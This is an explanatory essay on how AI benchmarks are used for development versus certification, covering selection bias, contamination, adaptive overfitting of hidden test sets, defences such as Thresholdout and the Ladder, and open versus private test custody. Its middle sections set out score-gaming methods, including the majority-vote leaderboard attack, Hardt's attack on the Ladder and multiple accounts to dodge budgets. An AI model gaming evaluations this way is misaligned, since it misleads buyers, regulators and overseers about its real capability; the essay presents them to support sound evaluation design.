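# Tests for Improving AI Systems, Tests for Certifying Them, and Who Should Hold the Test Data

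## One test, two uses

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, for measuring how well an AI system performs. Each question or task, together with its answer key or scoring rule, is called an item. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, observes that developers often see benchmarks as a cheap and quick source of feedback and may run them throughout development. Buyers and regulators use the same scores to judge whether a finished system is good enough for some purpose. These two uses make different demands on a test, and using a test during development can make it less reliable for judging the finished system.

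Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model that answers customers' questions about insurance policies, varying the training data and how long training runs. The team runs all 20 on a test of 500 items. Version 14 scores highest, with 81% correct, so the team ships it and includes the score in its report to buyers. Because the team chose the version with the highest score, the 81% reflects both skill and luck with these particular items, and buyers who treat it as a forecast for new questions will on average expect too much. The team hasn't cheated, and version 14 was probably still a sensible choice.

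### Training, validation and test data

The standard way to avoid this mistake in machine learning is to divide the available data into three sets. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its answers fit the examples. The developers then use the validation set to compare versions and settings and choose among them. They use the test set only after they have finished choosing, and only to estimate how well the chosen version will do on material that wasn't used to build it.

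The separation matters because a flexible model can memorise its examples. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of a system that marks tumours on brain scans. If the system has trained on every available patient, it will score perfectly on those patients and may fail completely on the next one. Gal, who teaches machine learning at Oxford and has run public competitions in the field, describes how organisers often guard against this. They publish a training set and keep two other sets private. They use the first private set for a public ranking, so entrants learn how they are doing without seeing the data, and the second to decide the true result. They need the second because entrants can overfit the first (tune their systems to the quirks of its items) just by seeing whether their score has improved.

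The insurance team used its 500 items as a validation set, then reported the score as if it came from a test set. To get an unbiased score, the team needed to run only version 14, once, on a new set of items.

The more a test influences a system, the less reliably it measures that system. Certification, which means using a score to tell others that a system reaches a stated level, weakens the test least. If the team runs a finished system on the test once and changes nothing afterwards, the test has no influence on the system. Selection weakens the test more, because the team uses scores to choose among candidate models, methods or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), and so the scores shape what it ships. The effect grows with adaptive reuse, in which the team builds each new version in light of the previous version's score on the same items. Training on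 the items weakens the test most, because the model can then give the right answers from memory, without the skill the test was meant to measure. A test used for selection or training is an improvement target.

Developers can train on test items by accident, because they gather training text from the web in bulk and public tests are on the web too. Contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close copies in a system's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, treats contamination as a separate hazard from the overfitting that repeated testing can cause. Secrecy can prevent contamination, but it does little against selection, which requires only the scores. A held-out test, whose items stayed hidden from the people and processes that built the system, can therefore still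 become less reliable with repeated use.

### Formative and summative evaluation

Educational researchers ran into a related problem in the 1960s. American reformers had spent millions of dollars on new textbooks and teaching methods, but evaluators did not compare what students learned on the new and old courses until the new textbooks were in print. Many students on the new courses had learned very little, and Johnson and Dick (2012), in *Evaluation In Instructional Design*, report that leading figures in the field thought someone should have found this out sooner. One of them, the philosopher Michael Scriven, responded in 1967 by naming two roles of evaluation.

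Scriven (1972), in *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German translation of that essay, defines the roles partly by where the results go. The results of formative evaluation stay inside the institution developing the curriculum, which uses them to improve it. They might show, for example, whether a draft takes up too much teaching time. The results of summative evaluation go to people outside, such as school officials deciding whether the finished curriculum is enough better than the alternatives to justify the cost of adopting it. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, retell an analogy that Scriven took from the evaluator Robert Stake, in which evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste it.

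One tasting can also serve both purposes. A Michelin inspector's opinion is summative for readers of the guide and formative for the chef. Clinton and Hattie conclude that whether a test is formative or summative depends only on the purpose for which its results are interpreted. They also recall Scriven's remark that a formative evaluation can become summative by default, when someone has to make a budget decision and has no other evidence. Something similar happens when a company needs a score for its sales material and has only the one it used to choose between candidate systems.

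The psychologist Lee Cronbach thought evaluation did more good by improving courses still in development than by appraising products already on sale. Scriven answered with the example of primary-school reading books from the late 1950s that were successful but racist, and that schools dropped only after a negative summative evaluation. *The Many Functions of Evaluation in Education* (Phillips, 2018) describes the dispute about authority behind this disagreement. Cronbach held that in a democracy an evaluator should inform the interested parties and let them judge, which Scriven regarded as shirking. Anyone who runs a test for others must likewise choose between reporting a score and declaring a pass.

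Scriven also recommended that, where possible, different people should do the formative and the summative work, since an evaluator who comes to share the developers' aims easily loses the distance needed for a fair verdict. Similarly, Gal argues that in AI safety tests, the person who designs the measure of risk should not also attack the system to expose its worst behaviour. Someone doing both may attack half-heartedly, leave loopholes in the measure, or even tune the attack on the test items to get a more alarming number.

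### Koyejo's grid

*Compass and certificate* (Koyejo, 2026) applies Scriven's distinction to AI benchmarks. The essay opens with a familiar argument in which a policy researcher calls benchmarks broken and a machine-learning researcher replies that they have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo, who works on AI measurement at Stanford, thinks both are right because they have different uses of the number in mind. It can serve as a compass, showing which way improvement lies, or as a certificate that a system is fit for use. The essay draws on interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) that fit this account. Practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.

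The grid comes from asking who acts on the score, and whether that person reads it as a direction (better or worse than something else) or as a level (good enough or not). With the insurance model as the example, it looks like this:

| | Score read as a direction | Score read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The builder acts on it | Is version 14 better than version 13? | Does version 14 clear the company's own bar for release? |
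| An outsider acts on it | Which of three vendors' models ranks highest? | Is this model good enough to put in front of customers? |

Formative use usually sits at the top left and summative use at the bottom right. Koyejo adds that the purpose sets the standard of evidence, while the audience and the reading only tend to vary with the purpose. The failure to watch for is migration, the essay's term for moving a number from one cell to another without gathering the evidence that the new use requires. The team's 81% migrated from the top left to the bottom right when it was written up in a report.

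For Koyejo, then, "compass" and "certificate" are claims about which decision a score may support, not descriptions of datasets, so nobody can say whether a benchmark is valid until someone names the decision. This agrees with Clinton and Hattie on school tests, but with AI the items' earlier use also matters. Once the team has chosen version 14 by its score on the 500 items, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of the version's performance, even if the team later uses it for a different purpose. The same items might still work well for certifying another company's model, if nobody had tuned that model on them.

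A test used only to show the direction of progress can also mislead. Koyejo relies mainly on a retest of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to show that direction can hold up when score levels don't. Accuracy fell on new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. The essay presents this only as proof that such a result is possible. Some developers also train harder than others on the kind of task a benchmark sets. This isn't contamination, because no test items leak, but it can still distort the ranking.

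The two uses also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. A builder who misreads a score pursues a gain that is not real and wastes a training cycle. When a certificate is wrong, a system that was not ready reaches users who had no part in the measurement. A builder's error can harm those users too, but only if a later release decision fails to catch it. Koyejo infers that formative work can tolerate a rough signal, even a partly gamed one. Scriven was stricter, and in a passage that Clinton and Hattie quote, he warned that careless formative evaluation sends a project off course. The two positions differ less than they seem to. A builder can tolerate scores that all run five points too high, as long as the better version still scores higher. If the scores rank the versions wrongly, each round of development starts from the wrong version, and the losses accumulate.

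According to Koyejo, regulators have the hardest case. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before it commits. A regulator often has to demand evidence in advance or step in after the harm, and firms will optimise against whatever standard it sets. Gal cites Volkswagen as an extreme example. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's cars switched to a low-pollution mode under laboratory conditions but emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the permitted level on the road.

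### The powers that make up custody

If using a test to improve an AI system makes the test weaker evidence for certifying that system, it matters who has access to the items and scores. Custody is control over who can see, run, score, change and retire a test's items, and the party with that control is the custodian. These powers can be split among different parties, though people often speak as if a test were either public or secret.

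- Writing the items. The writer turns a test design (what the test should measure, and the evidence that it does) into test content (the items, keys and scoring rules). A custodian can publish the design and keep the content secret, though the writers will always know what they wrote.
- Storing them. Whoever keeps the files decides who gets a copy, and anyone with a copy can train on it, deliberately or by accident.
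- Running the test. The runner gives the items to the system, scores the answers and sets the conditions. Those conditions can move the result a good deal. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that on multi-step tasks the score depends substantially on the scaffold, the software around a model that handles its searching, its use of tools and its recovery from errors.
- Seeing total scores. This is one number per system, and it is all that selection and adaptive reuse require.
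- Seeing item-level results. Truong and Koyejo describe the output of any evaluation as a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, their table has 134 rows and 500 columns. A total score boils one row down to a single number. The full row tells a developer exactly which items its system failed, and so where to aim the next round of training. Outsiders can use the same detail to check a result or to spot a faulty item, and Burden and colleagues count item-level reporting as a gain in transparency.
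- Publishing. The custodian may release the items, the scores, both or neither, and may announce a pass or leave readers to judge.
- Retiring items and bringing in new ones. This keeps a test fresh at some cost in comparability. The programming benchmark LiveCodeBench has grown to 1,055 problems, but Truong and Koyejo note that the older of its 72 models faced only 713 or 880 of them, so old and new totals do not rest on the same questions.

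The insurance company in the example could have held all seven powers over its test. In the competitions that Gal describes, the organisers store the two private sets and run the systems. Entrants see their standing on one set, but only the organisers see results on the other until the contest ends.

A test can have five main kinds of custodian. The public holds it when the items and answer keys are published for anyone to run and inspect. A developer can keep it private and run it on its own models. An independent evaluator, such as a university group, a non-profit or a testing firm, can keep the items and run them on systems that others have built, and so can a public authority, whether a regulator or a state testing institute. Several parties can also divide the powers of custody so that none of them sees or controls the whole test.

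## How choosing by a score makes the score too high

The amount of luck in the insurance team's winning score of 81% depends on how many versions the team tried, how many items the test had and how much the versions really differed. The arithmetic is easiest when the versions don't differ. Suppose another team has 20 versions that each have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning each would correctly answer 70% of all the questions customers might ask.

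### Twenty equally good versions

A version's score on a test of 500 randomly drawn items will usually differ slightly from its true accuracy. The typical size of the difference is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items. For versions with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.05 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them should score between 68% and 72%.

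The highest of the 20 scores will probably be well above 70%. If the versions' errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy on average by

κ(K) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where K is the number of versions and κ(K) is the expected value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 versions κ is 1.87, which makes the excess 3.8 points. The team can expect its winner to score about 73.8% on the test and 70% on new questions. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

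The bias grows slowly as the team tries more versions. With 100 versions κ is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24, so even 1,000 equally good versions would raise the winner's expected score only to 76.6%. The bias also shrinks slowly as the team adds items, because halving it takes four times as many.

A pass mark makes the problem more serious. Suppose a buyer requires 72%. A single version with a true accuracy of 70% will pass about one time in six. If the team tests all 20 versions and submits one that passes, its chance of having at least one to submit is 1 − (5/6)^20, or about 97%. The buyer sees a passing score in either case, and can't interpret it without knowing how many versions the team tried.

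### Shared errors and real differences

Real versions of a model rarely have independent errors. They come from the same team and similar training data, so they tend to fail on the same items. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all 20 scores rise together, so only the luck that differs between versions biases the choice. If the errors of every pair of versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 cuts the 3.8 points to 2.7, and 0.8 cuts them to 1.7.

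Versions usually differ in quality as well, so choosing the highest score also brings a real gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula that separates this gain from luck. Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true accuracies, and e the standard deviation of the error specific to each version. On average, the winner scores κ(K) × √(s² + e²) above the average version. A share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. The formula assumes normal distributions and test items that nobody has used for earlier choices.

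If the 20 versions' true accuracies average 70% and have a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the independent errors, the winner should score about 75.4% and have a true accuracy of about 72.7%. The team gains about 2.7 points of true accuracy over the average version by choosing the top scorer, but the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by about another 2.7 points.

Hu and Tang tested the formula on small language models that rewrote their own instructions. They chose the best rewrite on one set of items, then measured its lead again on other items to see how much of it was real. The formula predicted the real share with an average error of 0.06, though it overestimated that share where a few rewrites were disastrous. With only 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the setting.

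Public leaderboards show the same bias on a larger scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's items, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. Because every model was scored on the same sampled items, the method preserves the correlation between their errors.

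SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries and 500 items, and its two leaders were tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated the excess at 0.9 points. It would have been nearly 5 points if the entries had been equally good and their errors independent, but shared errors and real differences in quality made it much smaller. An excess of 0.9 points still mattered for claims of progress, because seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 items to 3.86 points on a test with 50.

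As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's items and rescored them on the other half. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. They point out that keeping the items secret doesn't remove the bias, because it comes from which items happened to be chosen.

### When each version depends on earlier scores

In the examples so far, the team built all its versions before seeing any scores. Adaptive reuse, in which a developer uses earlier scores to design later versions, can inflate scores much more, because each score reveals a little about the answer key and the developer can combine information from many scores.

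Suppose a competitor who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The competitor submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random and learns only the total score of each. Most scores fall within a few points of 50%. A sheet that scored 49% is as useful as one that scored 51%, because reversing all its answers raises its score to 51%. After reversing every sheet that scored below 50%, the competitor has 100 sheets that average about 51.3%.

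The competitor then answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sheets. Each sheet is only slightly more accurate than guessing, but the vote combines these small advantages and is right on about 60% of the questions. On a fresh test the same method scores 50%, since the competitor still knows nothing about the subject.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the weak sheets, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives code for the version that reverses them. The table compares the expected scores on 1,000 items from the vote and from keeping the best random sheet, calculated with a normal approximation.

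| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either one on a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. Hardt replaces the answer sheets with arbitrary rules that assign an answer to any question, and a developer could build such rules into a model without ever seeing the test.

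Few developers would set out to do this, but an honest procedure can have a similar result. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 possible clues for predicting a yes-or-no label. The analyst keeps the clues that point the same way in both sets, combines the 500 strongest, and then tests the combination on the held-out set again. The researchers had generated all the data at random, so no method could do better than 50%, but the combination scored over 63% on the reused held-out set.

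Hu and Tang found the same thing in their self-improving models. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of items. The model learned about its mistakes from a separate pool of examples, so the fixed set influenced the outcome only through its scores. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy did not improve.

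In theory, adaptive choice is so much worse because the error can grow much faster with the number of scores. If a developer fixes k versions before seeing any scores on n test items, the largest error among the k scores grows like √((log k)/n). With 1,000 items, the standard bound gives 95% confidence that 100 scores are all within 6.4 points of the truth. For 10,000 scores, the margin is 8.0 points. If the developer chooses adaptively and the custodian returns exact scores, the error can grow like √(k/n), as it does in the voting attack.

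The number of items a custodian needs differs in the same way. In Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, it grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, k, when the versions are fixed, and in direct proportion to k when they are adaptive and the scores are exact. Adding random noise to every score reduces the growth to √k × (log k)^1.5, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 takes about 28 times as many items instead of 100 times. If developers choose versions in r batches and see the scores only between batches, a suitable method needs items in proportion to r × log k.

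Hardt cites proofs that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no practical method, including adding noise, can give accurate scores for more than about n² adaptive submissions to a test of n items. For a test of 1,000 items, that is about a million submissions, far more than most custodians would allow.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a procedure that lets a developer consult a held-out set many times. The developer has full access to an open set of examples, and the custodian keeps the held-out set hidden. The custodian chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget of corrections, and then works as follows.

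1. The custodian scores each submitted model on both sets.
2. The custodian compares the gap between the two scores with the threshold, after adding a small random amount to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the custodian returns the open-set score. The developer could already calculate that score, and learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees with it.
4. If the gap is larger, the custodian returns the hidden-set score with some random noise added, and deducts one correction from the budget.
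5. When the budget runs out, the custodian stops answering.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, a property computer scientists first developed to protect personal records. This means that changing any single item in the hidden set would hardly change the probability of any answer, so a developer who sees only these answers can't tune a model closely to particular items.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth until the developer has overfitted the open set B times, where B is the budget. The number of hidden items required is proportional to B(log m)/τ², or roughly √B(log m)/τ² for large budgets, where m is the number of submissions. A developer can therefore make a huge number of submissions as long as few of them overfit. The proof holds however the developer chooses models, but only if the hidden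 items are independent random draws from the material the test is supposed to represent.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a custodian wants to handle 100 submissions and 10 corrections, and to keep every answer within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Using the constants in the proof, the custodian would need about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings and a different kind of noise. With those, Thresholdout prevented the analyst's false 63% score on 10,000 hidden examples, and when the researchers planted 20 real clues in the data, the analyst still found a good classifier. The evidence that the method works with a dataset of realistic size comes from these simulations.

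Many AI benchmarks have no open set that matches the hidden one, but the proof also works with any other estimate of the model's accuracy. A developer could submit a score predicted from its own tests, and the custodian could confirm or correct it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method for competitions, where a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for each team's best entry so far. The custodian chooses a step, say 2 points, and records the team's lowest error rate. When the team submits a new model, the custodian calculates its error rate on the hidden answers. If that rate is lower than the record by more than the step, the custodian publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the custodian shows the old record again, and the team doesn't learn how close it came.

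The method works because the published record can change only a limited number of times. With a 2-point step, it can fall at most about 50 times, however many models the team submits. Every other answer repeats what the team already knew, so the team has very little information to combine.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published record stays within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the team's true best error rate, with high probability and however the team chooses its k submissions. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant multiple of √(log k/n), even when the team fixes its models in advance. Because of the cube root, halving the first bound takes about eight times as many test items (n), compared with four times as many for an ordinary score.

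This proof also gives only a weak guarantee for a test of ordinary size. For 100 submissions and 95% confidence, its constants limit the error to about 33 points on 1,000 items and about 7 points on 100,000. The Ladder did much better in simulation, when Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. Exact scores became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias was no larger than one would expect from the best of the random sheets.

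For that test they used a variant that sets its own step, accepting a new record only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best on the same items. They call this rule a heuristic because it doesn't account for the many comparisons a team makes or the dependence between them. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking hardly changed, and the few changes in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when developers haven't overfitted much.

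Blum and Hardt observe that developers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect already following the Ladder. Many developers may do this, which may help explain why measured overfitting in competitions and on ImageNet is often smaller than the theory allows.

The usual form of the Ladder keeps one record per team and assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a team has M accounts, the custodian needs about M/ε³ items to keep the error within ε, so ten accounts require ten times as many items as one. The custodian can instead keep one record for each place on the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt describe this version as more conservative, and it doesn't depend on the number of accounts.

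Hardt later found an attack that works against the original Ladder. The voting attack fails because random answer sheets soon stop setting records, and the attacker then stops learning anything. But an attacker who is already sure of some answers can deliberately get those wrong at first and correct a few with each submission. Each new sheet then has a good chance of setting a record, so the attacker keeps getting useful scores. Hardt's fix, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score. It improves the proven error rate from about 1/n^(1/3) to about 1/n^(0.4), and in simulation, noise three times the size of ordinary sampling error mostly defeated the attack.

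### What a custodian can do

The simplest protection is a submission budget, a limit on how many times each developer may have a model scored. The voting attack adds roughly √(k/n)/π to the score when k is much smaller than n. With exact scores on 1,000 items, 4 submissions would gain the attacker about 2 points and 25 would gain about 5. On 10,000 items, it would take about 250 submissions to gain 5 points. A more effective attack could gain more, so these figures are only a rough guide. The limit has to apply to the whole organisation, or a developer can get round it by opening more accounts.

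Rounding the scores gives limited protection against the voting attack. Kaggle rounded to about five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 items. A custodian who rounds scores should round coarsely and also limit submissions.

Reporting only real improvements, as the Ladder does, protects the published record better, but it gives developers less information, which can lead to worse systems. When Hu and Tang made their self-improving models accept a change only if it passed a strict significance test on 16 items, final accuracy on a question-sorting task was 7 to 12 points lower than when the models kept any change that scored better. Small improvements are hard to detect on a small test, and developers who aren't told about them may discard them. A custodian can avoid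 some of this loss by giving developers a separate practice set with full feedback.

For certification, the most dependable protection is still a final test set that each developer can use only once, after all selection is finished. Hu and Tang scored each model's starting and final instructions on 64 items not used in selection, and the average overstatement disappeared. Individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points, because 64 items are too few for a precise score.

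A custodian who sets a pass mark therefore needs a final test set that is large as well as unused. On 500 items, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a one-in-six chance of reaching a 72% pass mark on its only attempt. On 2,000 items, the chance is about one in 40. If the model fails and the developer retrains and resubmits it, the custodian should test it on new items, because each repeated attempt on the old set is another chance to pass by luck.

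## The case for open tests

A submission budget and a single-use final test both need a custodian who keeps the items hidden. An open test can use neither, because its items and answer keys are public. Supporters accept this because an open test gives many research groups the same goal and lets anyone rerun a result, find an error in the answer key, or compete with little money.

### The common task

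In the mid-1980s American funders had grown wary of AI research because researchers had often promised more than they delivered. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, describes how Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, responded. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech recordings, and he judged the projects he funded by how well their systems recognised the words. One early dataset, TIMIT, first came out on CD-ROM in 1988, with 10 sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test sets.

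The abstract of a 2011 talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science describes DARPA's approach as a guard against fraud that turned out to have other benefits. The most important may have been that it lowered barriers to entry and helped scientists communicate faster. The computer scientist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, recalls more frequent testing as another benefit. Researchers at first objected to an official test twice a year, but they were soon testing their own systems every hour.

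*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives Frederick Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM, much of the credit for what became known as the common task framework. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) lists the framework's ingredients as the statistician David Donoho set them out in 2017: a public training set, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they can't see. Some scientists still work this way. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) proposes that an independent referee score forecasts of physical systems against a hidden test set.

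A common task therefore doesn't require open items. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that under statistical theory, test sets should be locked in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. This made the hourly tests possible because nobody had to wait for a referee.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) explains how a common task lets people who have never met coordinate their work. Someone defines a task, publishes the data and fixes a metric, such as the share of words a system gets wrong. One group posts a score along with its code. Another group can rerun that code within minutes, change one part and see whether the score improves. If it does, the second group posts the new version for others to build on. Because everyone can reproduce the score,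 nobody has to trust the first group's account or agree with its theory of why the method works.

Donoho argues that the cycle needs shared data, shared code and a shared challenge, and that it fails if any one is missing. In the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, entrants had the data and the challenge but didn't have to share their code, so they couldn't easily build on each other's work. In much clinical research, only a few people are allowed to see the patient data. Researchers who share data and code but have no common challenge can check each other's results, but have no agreed score to improve.

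Donoho thinks these habits explain AI's rapid progress better than the invention of deep learning does. He points out that shared challenges had already brought large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and voices with older methods. The history can't show whether he is right, because companies were also spending billions on deep learning while the habits spread. The best-known scientific success of a common task also depended little on open items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who worked on predicting protein structures, as the first for benchmark-driven research. In CASP, that field's contest, entrants predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public.

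Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, agree that shared tests have helped the field, but they worry about the effect on what researchers write. Few papers on language processing included an evaluation in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. They fear that publication now depends on little besides a better score, so that authors no longer need to explain why a method works.

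The claim about small budgets has some support. David Aha was a doctoral student in 1987 when he put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine, and many researchers adopted it because it was easy to use and let them compare results. The Netflix Prize drew 5,169 teams. But free test items reduce only the cost of measuring a system, and building one may still be very expensive. According to *Datasets*, companies now build speech recognition on private data, and no major open benchmark supports training systems that could compete with theirs. Hardt, who defends benchmarks, is drawn to the argument that they favour the largest technology companies.

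### What HELM publishes

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford, is one of the most open benchmarks. It covers 42 scenarios, including summarising text, writing code and answering questions. It scores each model on seven metrics, including robustness, fairness and calibration (whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies). All models receive prompts in the same format. HELM's team publishes the prompts, the models' outputs, the scoring code and a list of known limitations, according to *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues.

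Suppose the insurance company from earlier published its test in the same way, and a vendor's model scored 64%. The vendor could read the answers that lost marks and find that the scoring code had rejected "£1,000" because the answer key had "1000". A buyer who sells only flood cover could calculate a score for the flood questions alone. A rival might notice that some answer keys follow a policy the company has since withdrawn. Any of them could correct these mistakes and rescore the stored answers without paying to run the model again. If the company had published only the 64%, they would have had to trust the score without checking it.

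The stored outputs are especially useful for commercial models, because nobody can repeat the original run if the owner changes or withdraws the model. They also let people answer questions that the benchmark's designers never asked.

HELM isn't completely open, because its medical version withholds some items to protect patients' confidentiality. Truong and colleagues prefer tests with private items and a public design, and they warn that developers can train on HELM's prompts, on purpose or by accident. They still rate trust in HELM as high, which they attribute largely to its openness and academic base.

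### Releasing the result for every item

Most developers and benchmark teams publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should also release each item, the exact input the model received, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, all in a standard format. Evaluators already produce these records whenever they run a test, but usually throw them away. The paper's accompanying archive, OpenEval, was built to show that a common format is practical. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Some of the data comes from records HELM had published.

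Two of their analyses use methods from educational testing. The first measures an item's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty is the average score that all the models achieved on the item. Discrimination is a correlation,

r = corr(x, T − x)

where x is a model's score on the item, T is its total score on the whole test, and the correlation runs across all the models. Subtracting x keeps the item from being compared with itself. A value close to 1 means that models which do well on the rest of the test also tend to get this item right. A negative value means that the better models tend to get it wrong, which is what one would expect if the answer key were mistaken.

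The researchers applied this to MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and to MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. Discrimination was 0.84 on one MMLU item but near zero or negative on two others, where some models that did well elsewhere did worse. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weak items, as its designers had intended, though some remained even after expert review. Many of its items had also become easy for the 72 recent models in the sample, a sign that the test was approaching saturation, where leading systems' scores are too close to tell them apart.

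A poor value doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since the item may be ambiguous or may test a skill that the rest of the test doesn't. Models also share training data and are often derived from one another, so 72 models provide less independent evidence than 72 students would. However, the estimates for MMLU-Pro remained stable when the researchers resampled from a larger pool of 122 models and when they left out each developer's models in turn.

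The second analysis, factor analysis, finds groups of items on which the same models tend to succeed or fail. The researchers applied it to a task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning problems. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. If the task measured only deduction, which models got an item right should depend little on its answer. But the items fell into three groups largely by answer, with all 240 "sheep" items in one, nearly all the "wolf" items in another, and most of the "mouse" and "cat" items in the third. Scores on the task therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, which a total score would not show.

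Releasing test items could make contamination worse. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers can remove test items from their training data only if they know what the items are, and that outsiders can look for signs of contamination only if they can see the models' responses. This works for developers who want to avoid contamination, but a dishonest developer could train on the released items.

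The paper also allows custodians to hold some items back, share others only with registered researchers, or release items after a delay, such as one round of evaluation. If models do much better on the released items than on equally hard hidden ones, contamination is a likely explanation. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how well these safeguards would work over the long term. The safeguards also somewhat reduce the openness they are meant to protect, because hidden items require a custodian whom others trust.

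### New items instead of secret ones

Those who want every test item public have another answer to contamination, which is for custodians to continually add to the test and adapt it. They argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours people with privileged access. Truong and colleagues describe this view but do not share it.

Researchers already replace whole tests that have become too easy. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) treats every common task as temporary and gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In February 1999, the best method on its public leaderboard misread 0.7% of the test digits. Many later methods misread less than 0.5%, and researchers moved on to harder image tests such as ImageNet.

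Custodians can also renew a test in stages and record when each item first appeared. The dates show which problems a model can't have trained on because they were written after its training data was collected. Truong and colleagues cite an informal check of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The model solved all 10 older problems and none of the 10 recent ones. A split that extreme would almost never happen by chance if the two sets were equally hard for the model. The newer problems may have been somewhat harder, but memorisation is the more natural explanation.

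LiveCodeBench, the growing programming benchmark mentioned earlier, builds this check into its procedure.

1. The organisers collect new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, along with tests that check whether a program solves them.
2. They record the date on which each problem appeared.
3. They compare those dates with each model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.
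4. A reader chooses a period after the cutoffs of the models of interest, and the leaderboard recalculates their scores using only problems from that period.

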